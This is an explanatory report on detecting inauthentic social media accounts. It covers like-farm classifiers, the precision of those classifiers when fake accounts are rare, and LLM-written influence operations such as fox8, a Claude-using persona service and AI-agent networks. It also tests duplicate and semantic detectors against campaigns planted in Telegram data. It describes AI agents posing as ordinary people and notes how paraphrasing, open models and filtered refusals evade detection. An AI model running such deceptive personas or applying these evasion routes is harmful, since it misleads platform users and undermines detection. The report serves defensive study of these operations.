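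A classifier using only lexical features found all 113 BoostLikes accounts in its test and flagged none of the 240 ordinary ones. The lexical tests are smaller because they leave out accounts with no English posts. The researchers report that 14% of ordinary accounts and between 3% and 22% of farm accounts had none. For the combined test, they put these accounts back and set their lexical features to zero. This may explain why the combined classifier missed four BoostLikes accounts, since its test contained four more of them than the lexical test did.

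Over all six tests, the combined classifiers found 742 of 779 farm accounts and raised six false alarms.

Ikram and colleagues added features one at a time to see which mattered most. Average word length and average words per post improved the classifier most. This is only a rough guide to their importance, because the gain from each feature depends on which features were added before it.

They also compared the support vector machine with five other kinds of classifier, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

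F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The support vector machine scored between 96% and 98% on the six orders. Decision trees scored between 83% and 96%, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, between 78% and 88%. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent, scored between 53% and 81%. The researchers say that random forests and naive Bayes overfitted the training data and needed more careful tuning. The support vector machine's higher scores may therefore partly reflect the work that went into tuning it.

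The error counts above come from the 2015 paper. The 2017 version has almost the same percentages for the combined features, but its counts differ and do not fit their headings. For BoostLikes, it lists 116 farm accounts found and four missed, which makes 120, but the test had only 117. The counts add up if the headings for missed farm accounts and wrongly flagged ordinary accounts were swapped, but then they no longer match the percentages. The 2015 counts are more likely to be right because they match both the test sizes and the percentages. If the 2017 counts were correct under swapped headings, the BoostLikes classifier would have wrongly flagged four ordinary accounts instead of one.

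### What the classifiers may have learned

The farm accounts used to test each of the six classifiers came from farms in its training data. Accounts from one farm share an operator, and often a list of comments, so the test accounts resembled the training accounts more than a new farm's accounts would. The experiments do not include the obvious check, which is to train on the three burst farms and test on BoostLikes. They show that someone who has already bought likes from a farm can recognise more of that farm's accounts, which is useful but much narrower than recognising like farms in general.

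The accounts' age and country could also explain the perfect result on BoostLikes. Most of these accounts were American, and 89% of the likers were under 25, compared with 47% of Facebook users. The ordinary accounts were a random sample, not matched by country or age. A classifier could therefore score very well on this test by learning how young Americans write, without learning anything about like farms. It would then flag many ordinary young Americans, but the test might not show this because they were probably rare among its 282 ordinary accounts.

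Ikram and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the 2017 version, noting that the lexical features may reflect where users live, especially if only one group consists of native English speakers. They respond by combining both kinds of features, but the combined classifier can still rely on the lexical ones. A better test would compare the BoostLikes accounts with ordinary American accounts of similar age.

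For the worldwide orders, the classifier also judged style from a small part of what the accounts had posted, much of it probably not in their owners' first language. Only about 10% of the typical account's posts were in English in AuthenticLikes' order, and about 15% in SocialFormula's.

### Precision when fakes are rare

About 29% of the accounts in the BoostLikes test were fake, so the precision of 99% applies to a population with that mix. The formula given earlier converts it to other base rates. The combined classifier caught 113 of 117 farm accounts, a recall of 96.6%, and flagged 1 of 282 ordinary accounts, a false-positive rate of 0.35%. If 5% of accounts are fake, its precision is

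(0.05 × 0.966) / (0.05 × 0.966 + 0.95 × 0.0035) = 93%

At a base rate of 0.5%, precision falls to 58%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the 2017 counts with their headings swapped.

| Share of fake accounts | Precision, 1 of 282 flagged | Precision, 4 of 282 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (the test) | 99% | 97% |
| 5% | 93% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 58% | 26% |

Three more false alarms would hardly change the test result, but they would more than halve the precision at the lowest base rate. Because the test produced only one false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.01% to 2%. At a base rate of 0.5%, the precision could be anywhere from about 20% to 98%. Adding the other five tests would narrow this range less than adding five independent tests, because they drew on the same group of ordinary accounts.

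The lower base rate is probably more relevant, because Meta's estimate of 4% to 5% covers every kind of fake account, and the BoostLikes classifier has only been shown to find BoostLikes accounts. If one fake account in ten were of this type and the classifier missed all the others, its precision at a 5% base rate would be about 59%, almost the same as at a 0.5% base rate.

The classifier would be much less precise if it searched the whole platform for a single farm. Cao and colleagues write that Facebook had more than 600 million daily users and that a campaign often involved thousands of malicious accounts. At the test's false-positive rate, searching 600 million users for a farm of 5,000 accounts would flag about 2.1 million ordinary people, or roughly 440 for every farm account found.

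The classifier makes more sense as a second step. A platform could run it only on the accounts that liked a page with a suspicious history. If half of those accounts came from a farm, the precision would be above 99%, assuming that the false-positive rate were the same for the page's genuine fans.

### The expected cost of evasion

Ikram and colleagues expected the classifier to be expensive to evade. Farms used scripts with prepared comments or low-paid workers, and both would have to write posts as varied as real people's. Because the features depend on one another, a farm that used longer words to look more normal would also change its readability scores, and unreadable text would not make the account look real.

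They accept that a farm can imitate any single feature, and in a simulation for the 2017 version the classifier did much worse once farm accounts copied many features from ordinary users. Their case therefore depends on how expensive it is to produce varied, readable text for thousands of accounts. In 2015, that meant paying people to write it or building better scripts.

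## Why language models remove the cost of varied text

A language model gives like farms a cheaper way to vary their posts than paying writers or building better scripts. The argument that this undermines the like-farm method has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Like farms repeated themselves because varied writing cost labour.
2. A language model writes varied, fluent text for almost nothing.
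3. People who run inauthentic accounts use language models to write their posts.
4. Features that exposed fake accounts because writing was expensive have therefore become weaker.

### The labour behind a timeline

Ikram and colleagues inferred from the timelines that varied writing was too expensive for farms, without evidence from anyone who worked at one. The prices they paid make the inference plausible. BoostLikes delivered 621 likes for $190, and its accounts averaged 1,330 words of English on their timelines. At 40 words a minute, typing all 621 timelines would take about 344 hours. If the whole $190 had gone to the typists, they would have earned 55 cents an hour. The farm could spread the cost by selling likes from the same accounts to other customers, but the accounts had liked few pages, not all of which would have belonged to customers.

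The cheapest order, from SocialFormula, cost 1.5 cents a like, and its accounts had the least English text, at 227 words. The two most expensive orders came from the accounts with the most text. But among the three orders in between, the cheaper ones came from accounts with more text, so price and amount of text were only loosely related.

Farms may also have written poorly because they had no need to do better. Facebook's CopyCatch and SynchroTrap did not analyze how accounts wrote. If farms wrote badly because nobody checked, they would have started to write better once a platform used lexical features against them, and the cost of writing would then have determined how far they could improve.

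### The price of generated text

Yang and Menczer (2023) noted in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* that anyone could already generate large volumes of text at "a nominal expense" through the paid service of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When that service opened in March 2023, it cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 750 English words.

At that price, the 1,330 words on a BoostLikes timeline would cost about a third of a cent. If the operator also paid for a separate 150-word instruction for each of the account's 76 or so visible posts, the total would be about 3.4 cents per account, or $21 for all 621 accounts. This is about a ninth of what the researchers paid for one order, and the text would stay on the timelines for every later customer.

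A language model also makes it easy to write in a foreign language. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes an operation, probably Iranian, whose operators gave ChatGPT instructions in Persian and received batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts on X (formerly Twitter) then posted the comments while posing as residents of the target countries. The farms of 2014 seem to have lacked this ability, since the typical account in their worldwide orders had few posts in English.

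The second premise is therefore close to certain for price and fluency, but variety depends more on the operator. Someone who asks a model for the same message a hundred times will get a hundred wordings of one message, which a detector may still be able to match.

### The fox8 botnet

The first well-documented case of a large botnet (a group of automated accounts under one operator) posting ChatGPT's output is fox8, which Yang and Menczer found on Twitter in 2023. They found it because the operator had mistakenly published some of ChatGPT's refusals, which can happen when an operator doesn't read the output before publishing it. When a user asked for something that OpenAI's rules forbade, ChatGPT typically returned a refusal containing the words "as an AI language model".

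The researchers searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand, and 76 were probably humans sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news (unrelated to the real news outlet fox8.com), cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites, and these accounts make up the known botnet.

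Further checks supported the idea of a single operator. The three websites shared an IP address and were all registered within two days in February 2023. They copied their articles from outlets such as Forbes and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The accounts had an average of about 14 followers inside the group, and they replied to one another about 12 times as often as accounts in a comparison group that had also posted the phrase.

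ChatGPT seems to have written original tweets and replies, many of them about cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program with fixed probabilities set how often each account would tweet, reply or retweet. On average, 26% of an account's activity was original tweets, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. They could not confirm that a model had written everything, because they were certain only about the refusals.

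The refusals also reveal something about the operator's instructions. Of the 1,205 refusals in the accounts' recent tweets, 81% were responses to requests for harmful or hateful content, and 12% were responses to requests for things the model could not do, such as browsing Twitter. Harmful or hateful requests probably made up a much smaller share of all the instructions, since harmless requests rarely produce refusals.

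### Operations that model providers found

*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, each account with its own political persona. The operator used Claude to write comments and prompts for image generators, and also to choose whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found the operation by analysing large numbers of conversations for patterns of misuse, and banned the operator.

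This is the closest documented case to a like farm, because a business sold the activity of many accounts to several customers. However, it sold political influence, and a client who only wants more likes on a page doesn't need accounts with personas. The other cases involve political campaigns or the promotion of websites. There is therefore strong evidence that operators use language models for those purposes, but little evidence that they use them in the trade in likes that Ikram and colleagues studied.

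OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One generated comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity prices, and the other generated comments attacking American tariffs. Accounts on X that were probably inauthentic posted the tariff group's short English comments. That group also generated large batches of comments in Chinese. OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts.

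X later reported a much larger farm of about 200,000 accounts, some 200 of which posted about data centers (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, 2026). The announcement included no figures for reach and no explanation of what the other accounts were doing. It is also weak evidence for the use of language models, because X did not say how the accounts produced their posts.

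In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign it called "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish nearly 100 articles, which they placed on small and midsize news and opinion sites. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), dozens of these batches were hostile replies to posts by Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, and other comments promoted the operators' own articles.

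The comments received few likes, views or replies, but one outlet that published the campaign's articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook. OpenAI rated the campaign four on a six-point scale of impact, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026) attributes the rating to the placed articles. The operators got an audience by persuading editors to publish the articles, which is slower than generating replies in bulk.

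Generated text does not always replace paid work, either. The other campaign in the same OpenAI report, run from Russia, set up a fake research centre for Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but much of the centre's published material was original research by local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns strongly resembled operations from before the AI era, though AI had made some of the work easier.

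### Networks run by agents

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had built networks run by AI agents on open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on private hardware. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the investigation. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political content. US officials described this as one of the first cases in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

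The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that nearly 80,000 people followed them during the first half of the year. This is the largest audience in any of these cases, although a follower count can include other fake accounts. Officials said little about the Chinese campaign except that it had experimented with the same approach.

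One of the two Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that used the Chinese model DeepSeek. Its accounts commented on posts about the coming Israeli election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company denies running influence campaigns and says the project was research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Posting on both sides is consistent with that explanation, but a company selling engagement might do the same. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek conceded that it should have told the platforms about the test, and said the agents had not been very successful at boosting engagement.

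The table compares the five cases with the most detail about reach.

| Operation | Accounts | Who found it | Reported reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | 1,140 | University researchers | Average of 74 followers per account | Yang and Menczer |
| Influence service using Claude, 2025 | Over 100 | Model provider | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no viral posts | Anthropic |
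| Iranian articles and comments, 2025–26 | Seven personas, plus commenting accounts | Model provider | Few reactions to comments; articles in about a dozen outlets | Antoniuk |
| Iranian agent network, 2026 | Part of a total of thousands in three countries | US officials and security researchers | Nearly 80,000 followers | ChinaTechNews |
| IntelEye, 2026 | About 1,000 working | US officials, security researchers and Meta | Little success, by its own account | The Jerusalem Post |

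Apart from the Iranian agent network, none of these operations seems to have built a large following for its own accounts. Low reach matters less for a like farm, because its customers pay for likes and its accounts don't need readers. A fluent timeline only has to make its accounts look ordinary enough to stay online.

### Cases that nobody found

The known cases are not a random sample of LLM-operated accounts. Researchers found fox8 because it posted refusals, and Anthropic and OpenAI found operations that used their models. An operator who runs an open model on private hardware and deletes any output containing a refusal would avoid both kinds of detection. Yang and Menczer predicted in 2023 that operators would do this, and said fox8 was probably the tip of the iceberg.

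The refusals suggest that even fox8 was larger than its known part. Each of the 1,140 accounts had posted the telltale phrase at least once, so any account in the botnet that never did is missing from the count. The 1,205 refusals come to only about 1.06 per account. If slips were random and equally likely for every account, the number per account would follow a Poisson distribution with some mean λ, and the average among accounts with at least one slip would be

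λ / (1 − e^(−λ))

Setting this to 1.06 gives a λ of about 0.11, which means that about 89% of the accounts never made the mistake and the whole botnet had around 11,000 accounts. The researchers collected at most 200 recent tweets per account, so they may have missed older refusals. If the true average were 1.2, the estimate would fall to about 3,600. Accounts also differed in how much they posted. The calculation does not give a reliable size, but it suggests that the mistake exposed only a minority of the accounts.

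Over about four months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, without telling the users. The experiment came to light only because the researchers informed the forum's moderators afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Operators who run such accounts for gain have no reason to disclose them.

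A model provider has an operation's instructions, often in the operator's own language, but may not know which accounts posted the results. The platform has the accounts but has to guess whether a model wrote their posts. This helps explain why the OpenAI cases contain good evidence about the use of models but little about the number of accounts, while the opposite is true of the farm that X reported.

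Operations that use open models can still be detected. US officials and security researchers traced the agent networks, and Meta removed most of the IntelEye accounts. But nobody can calculate from such cases what share of fake accounts use a language model. OpenAI had uncovered about 30 covert operations in two and a half years, a count that depends on how many operators used its models and how carefully it looked. The cases do show that people run fake accounts with language models in several countries and for several purposes, which is enough to support the third premise.

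### The features that lose their value

Thirteen of the sixteen like-farm features (all twelve lexical features and the average number of words per post) measure text that the operator can now have a language model write. One line in the prompt is enough to fix the farms' unusually short posts. Lexical richness and readability are harder to set directly, but an operator can ask for the style of a particular kind of person or supply a real user's posts for the model to imitate.

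Ikram and colleagues expected the links between features to make evasion difficult. Those links were a reasonable defence against a farm that adjusted its comments by rule, for instance by swapping in longer words. They are a much weaker defence against a language model trained on ordinary writing, because fluent text will bring many of the features closer to their normal values at once.

The other three features do not depend in the same way on how hard it is to write text. Comments and likes per post come mostly from other people, and the operator chooses how much to re-share.

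Some operators will still write badly, because a farm that has no trouble with the platform has little reason to replace its old comment list, even for $21. Poor, repetitive writing is therefore still some evidence that an account is fake, but good writing is now much weaker evidence that it is real.

### The costs that remain

An operator who can generate unlimited text for free still needs accounts. IntelEye bought 10,000, but only about 1,000 worked, so each working account cost about ten times the purchase price. The agent networks may have lowered this cost by opening accounts themselves. That saves labour, but the platform still controls the registration requirements and how long new accounts survive.

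New accounts also need a history that makes them look established. OpenAI found an internal report in which the Chinese data-center operators planned to build believable everyday personas on Facebook with lifestyle, current-affairs and professional content, and then have the accounts interact to amplify their messages. A model can write the everyday posts, but the operator still has to spread them over months and keep the accounts online throughout. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, although the websites they promoted were only a few months old. The operator may have bought or stolen old accounts, or kept them in reserve, and any of these would have cost more than the tweets.

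Some details of an account are also outside the model's control. The Iranian operators of "Bogus Bylines" used VPNs to hide their location from OpenAI, but investigators found that people in Iran or elsewhere in West Asia were running the social media accounts of several of the operation's supposedly Western journalists.

Finally, somebody has to direct the accounts at a target. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators also used ChatGPT for this, asking for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms, and having it extract usernames and put links into worksheets. Software can make these jobs cheaper without changing the target. Replies meant to harass Iran International have to appear under its posts, and the fox8 accounts had to link to the websites they promoted, although only about 3% of their tweets did. A like farm has even less choice, because every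 account that fills an order must like the customer's page.

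## Duplicate text as a signal, and what rewording does to it

Accounts that work for the same customer often have to say the same thing. The sixteen like-farm features could not capture this, because each one described a single account. A detector that compares posts from different accounts can, even when the writing is fluent, as when a hundred accounts praise the same website in good English. How well the comparison works depends on what the detector counts as the same text.

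### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

To find exact duplicates, a program usually normalises the posts first, for example by converting them to lower case and removing extra spaces, so that trivial differences do not hide a match. It then computes a hash of each post, a short code that is always the same for the same text, and looks for repeated codes. This is quick enough for millions of posts.

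Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, used hashes to count exact duplicates on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents post. In the site's first three and a half days, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. Accounts with access to a language model can therefore still post repetitive text. Repetition is not always a sign of deception. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), 62.8% of Moltbook posts over 60 days were entries in a crypto-token scheme that used posts to record its operations.

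Near duplicates share most of their words. The simplest way to measure this is word overlap, or Jaccard similarity:

word overlap = distinct words that both texts contain / distinct words that either text contains

Take four invented comments about a phone:

- Original: "great phone, the battery lasts all day"
- One word changed: "good phone, the battery lasts all day"
- Paraphrase: "this phone runs from morning to night on one charge"
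- Complaint: "great phone, shame the battery lasts all of an hour"

The original and the changed copy have six words in common and eight distinct words between them, so their overlap is 6/8, or 0.75.

| Pair | Words in common | Distinct words in total | Word overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and changed copy | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Original and paraphrase | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
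| Changed copy and paraphrase | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Original and complaint | 6 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Cosine similarity, in the last column, treats each text as a list of weights, one for every word and, in this example, one for every pair of neighbouring words:

cosine similarity = sum of (weight in text A × weight in text B) / (length of A × length of B)

The length of a text here is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. For simplicity, the table gives every word and word pair the same weight, but detectors normally use TF-IDF weights, so a rare name counts for more than "the".

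By both measures, the paraphrase looks unrelated to the original, while the complaint looks fairly similar despite meaning the opposite. Counting words detects copying and light editing, but not whether two texts agree.

Semantic duplicates express the same thing in different words. A program can find them with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The program then compares two texts by computing the cosine similarity of their lists. Some embedding models cover several languages, so they can match a post with its translation. Measuring word overlap would miss this match, since an English text and its Russian translation share almost no words.

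Whatever the measure, researchers have to decide how similar two posts must be, and how close together in time, to count as a match. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) required a similarity of 0.7 within one day. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes an earlier study of stock-market scams that compared accounts by TF-IDF and kept only links with a similarity of at least 0.9. The two numbers come from different measures, so 0.9 is not necessarily stricter.

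### Scoring pairs of accounts

A single match proves little, because strangers often write the same short comment. Detectors therefore add up the evidence for each pair of accounts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method that many later studies follow. The researcher picks a type of item that accounts might have in common, such as words, images or links, and connects each account to the items it posted. The program then connects accounts to one another, more strongly the more items they have in common. Popular items count for less, because many accounts mention the same celebrity without coordinating. The program deletes the weak connections and reports the groups that remain.

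Pacheco and colleagues advise inspecting these groups by hand. The method finds accounts that behave alike, whether or not anyone means harm, and in their Twitter case studies the malicious groups contained people as well as likely bots. Some researchers link posts instead of accounts, then look up who wrote them. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, treats the two approaches as interchangeable.

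The scores have to allow for how much each account posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran into this problem in their study of Telegram, where the accounts are channels, one-way feeds to which people subscribe. In their first tests they simply counted matching posts, and large ordinary channels came out as more suspicious than the fake ones, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. They then divided by volume:

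pair score = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by channel A × posts by channel B)

Suppose two busy news channels each publish 1,000 posts in two weeks, and 100 pairs match. Their score is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Two campaign channels with 196 posts each and 56 matches score 56/196, or 0.29. The news channels look almost twice as suspicious by raw count, but the campaign channels' score is almost three times as high. A channel's final score is the sum of its five highest pair scores.

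Dividing by volume is only an approximate correction. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, estimated the similarity to expect by chance. They computed the TF-IDF cosine similarity of each pair of accounts from reposts, hashtags and links instead of text. They then repeatedly simulated unconnected accounts by keeping activity levels the same and assigning items at random, with popular items more likely to be drawn. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used about ten hashtags, and above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 uses each.

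One example from a Cuban influence operation shows how misleading the raw number can be. Two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, fewer than 1% of the random draws were as similar, which suggests coordination. For the more active pair, over 90% were, so the accounts were actually less alike than chance would predict. The share of random draws at least as similar as the real pair is a p-value:

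p = (1 + number of random draws at least as similar) / (1 + number of random draws)

Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by using 100,000 draws and multiplying the p-values across the three kinds of item, then across all of an account's partners. In nine operations that platforms had identified, this method had an average AUC of about 0.75. It separated one Venezuelan operation perfectly from ordinary accounts, but its AUC for one Iranian operation was 0.34, meaning that the ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation's. Correcting for activity removes one cause of false alarms, but it can't reveal an operation whose accounts don't share the items that the detector examines.

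### Planting campaigns in real Telegram data

Silva and colleagues had to rely on the platforms' labels, which cover only the operations that the platforms caught. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this by writing their own campaigns and adding them to real data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each. The real data was about 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted in English and Russian between March and August 2025, a period that included the June war between Iran and Israel. They did not post any of the campaigns on Telegram.

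Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, imitating the style of a real channel and reacting to that day's real headlines. Each channel also published posts pushing the campaign's message, usually four a day. Some of these fictional messages were about invented organisations, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys, while others were vague rumours with no distinctive name.

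The researchers varied how the channels expressed the message. In a copy campaign, every channel posted the same text. In a paraphrase campaign, each channel posted its own rewording, written by the model. In a cross-lingual campaign, half of the channels wrote in Russian. In a persona campaign, each channel restated the claim in its own borrowed style. The researchers also varied the timing, the links and the news background, and generated each of the 20 combinations three times.

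They tested five detectors:

- Identical text: two channels post the same normalised text within an hour. Telegram's labelled forwards do not count.
- Shared links: two channels post the same link within an hour.
- Synchrony: two channels post in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict.
- Word-based similarity: two posts within six hours of each other have a TF-IDF cosine similarity of at least 0.6.
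- Semantic similarity: two posts within six hours of each other have a multilingual embedding similarity of at least 0.85.

The table shows each detector's AUC for selected campaigns. "Synchronised" means all channels posted within five minutes of each other, and "spread out" means they posted over six hours. Unless otherwise noted in the row, each campaign had ten channels, posted four times a day and used no links.

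| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Word-based | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, synchronised | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, synchronised | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Same, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
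| Same, during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Same, vague message | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Same, vague message once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Persona, vague message once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Identical-text matching found the copy campaigns perfectly. On campaigns that reworded their message, its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Several of these values are well below 0.5 because some real channels repeat one another's text. For example, if every campaign channel scored zero and 18% of real channels scored above zero, the AUC would be 0.41.

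The shared-link and synchrony detectors were just as specialised. The link detector was perfect when the campaign's posts carried a common link and useless otherwise. The synchrony detector had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other and 0.42 to 0.54 when they did not. Each of the three detectors relies on a habit that a campaign may not have, so a low score from any of them is no evidence that a group of channels is independent.

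Rewording only partly weakened word-based similarity. Its AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93 for the ten-channel paraphrase, cross-lingual and persona campaigns about invented organisations in the calm period. The invented names probably explain this, because a paraphrase usually keeps the name and TF-IDF gives rare names a high weight. The AUC fell to 0.81 for a paraphrase campaign during the war, when real channels were posting far more, and to 0.63 for a campaign of only five channels. For vague messages, it was between 0.74 and 0.80 when the channels paraphrased or translated them but, oddly, 0.92 when they restated them in their own personas.

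Semantic similarity had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign that posted four messages a day, in all four styles and both languages. In the worst case, about nine of the ten channels it ranked highest belonged to the campaign. Most of the signal must have come from the campaigns' own messages, because the detector mostly failed to find campaigns that posted once a day, which had the same kind of cover posts. The cover posts may still have resembled each other more than a real operation's would, since the same model wrote them all from the same headlines, most of which came from Russian state outlets.

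The large gap between AUC and average precision described earlier occurred in the once-a-day campaigns. On average, at most one of the ten channels the detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

A rough calculation shows why. A channel with four campaign posts among 14 a day can match each partner on 4/14 of its output, for a pair score of 0.29 and a total of 1.43 over five partners. With one campaign post among 11, the pair score is 0.09 and the total is 0.45. This assumes that each campaign post matches exactly one post from each partner and that nothing else matches. Among the real channels whose scores the researchers examined for the first week of July, the median total was 0.14, and a tenth had a total of 0.44 or more. A frequent campaign would thus score well above almost every real channel, whereas a once-a-day campaign would only just reach the top tenth. In a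 population of 195, that tenth is about 20 channels, more than enough to fill an analyst's top ten.

### Which real channels the detectors flag

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold low enough to find 80% of the campaign's channels, then counted how many real channels it also flagged. With four campaign posts a day, the semantic detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the persona campaign that posted once a day, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 real channels for every 8 campaign channels found, a precision of about 20%.

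The rate of false alarms varied across political groups. The semantic detector flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views on geopolitics, 29% of those that gather open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of the pro-Russian channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. The channels most often flagged were those that pass on the same news agencies' reports or echo the same government, so their posts really were alike.

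The word-based detector made different errors. During the war it flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels (five of eight, so a weak estimate) and 56% of the intelligence aggregators, but only 8% of the Palestinian and Arab channels. Still, the same eight Israeli channels were safe from one detector in a calm period and mostly flagged by another in wartime, so an audit of one detector at one time is a poor guide to the errors of another detector at another time. Users of these methods would have to check errors for each group, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend, and repeat the check when the news changes.

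Language can also distort the ranking. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) combines four measures, including word variety and semantic similarity, into one coordination score for six real Telegram channels. Rybar, a pro-Russian channel that posts in Russian, ranked last in all six periods studied, even though its posts were semantically very alike. Its vocabulary was varied, and its phrases barely overlapped with those of English-language channels. The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough. Their result suggests that a combined score can also hide a strong signal in one of its parts, because the measures based on wording outweighed semantic similarity. Nobody knows which of the six channels were really coordinated, so we can't tell from the data which ranking was right.

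### A background that a model also wrote

In the tests described so far, a model wrote the campaign and mostly people wrote the rest. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran their campaigns inside the TeleTwin simulation, where the ordinary channels were language-model agents too, and every detector failed. The semantic detector had found one kind of paraphrase campaign perfectly in real data, but its AUC on that kind was 0.61 in one simulation run and 0.58 in the other. To find 80% of the campaign's channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones, not much better than picking at random.

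Part of the cause was dilution, because the campaign channels in the simulation published an average of 45.5 cover posts a day instead of 10. By the same rough calculation as before, a channel with four campaign posts among 49.5 a day would have a total score of 0.40, close to that of a once-a-day campaign in the real data, so dilution alone would have made the campaign hard to find.

Background similarity made it impossible to detect a campaign in the simulation. With no campaign present, the median score was 0.14 for the real channels and 6.1 for their simulated counterparts, about 40 times as high. The score is a total over five partners, so a typical simulated channel averaged more than one match per post with each partner, which can happen because one post can match several others. All of the agents ran on the same model and reacted to the same official news, so they kept publishing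 similar posts. The whole simulated platform therefore looked like one coordinated campaign by the detector's measure.

Real platforms will probably not become this uniform. TeleTwin's agents had no memory beyond a six-hour feed and a few sample posts. About half of their messages were about Gaza or Iran, compared with about a quarter of the real channels' messages, and a simple classifier distinguished their posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. People on a real platform use several different models, edit what the models write, and have their own interests. The figure of 40 is best read as a measure of one model's effect on a whole population of accounts, and as a warning to researchers who test detectors in simulations.

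The simulation also revealed a kind of error that does not depend on the exact figure. Text similarity cannot separate the members of a campaign from the people who came to believe it. In runs where several ordinary agents followed each campaign channel, 10 to 15 ordinary channels per run restated the campaign's claims in their posts without being instructed to. In runs where no ordinary agent followed the campaign, none did. In each paraphrase run, these persuaded channels made up 11 of the 64 to 66 ordinary channels that the semantic detector wrongly flagged.

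### Does the sameness of model output help?

If language models tend to give similar answers, accounts that use them might be detectable by their resemblance to each other. The main evidence for this similarity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some identical phrases.

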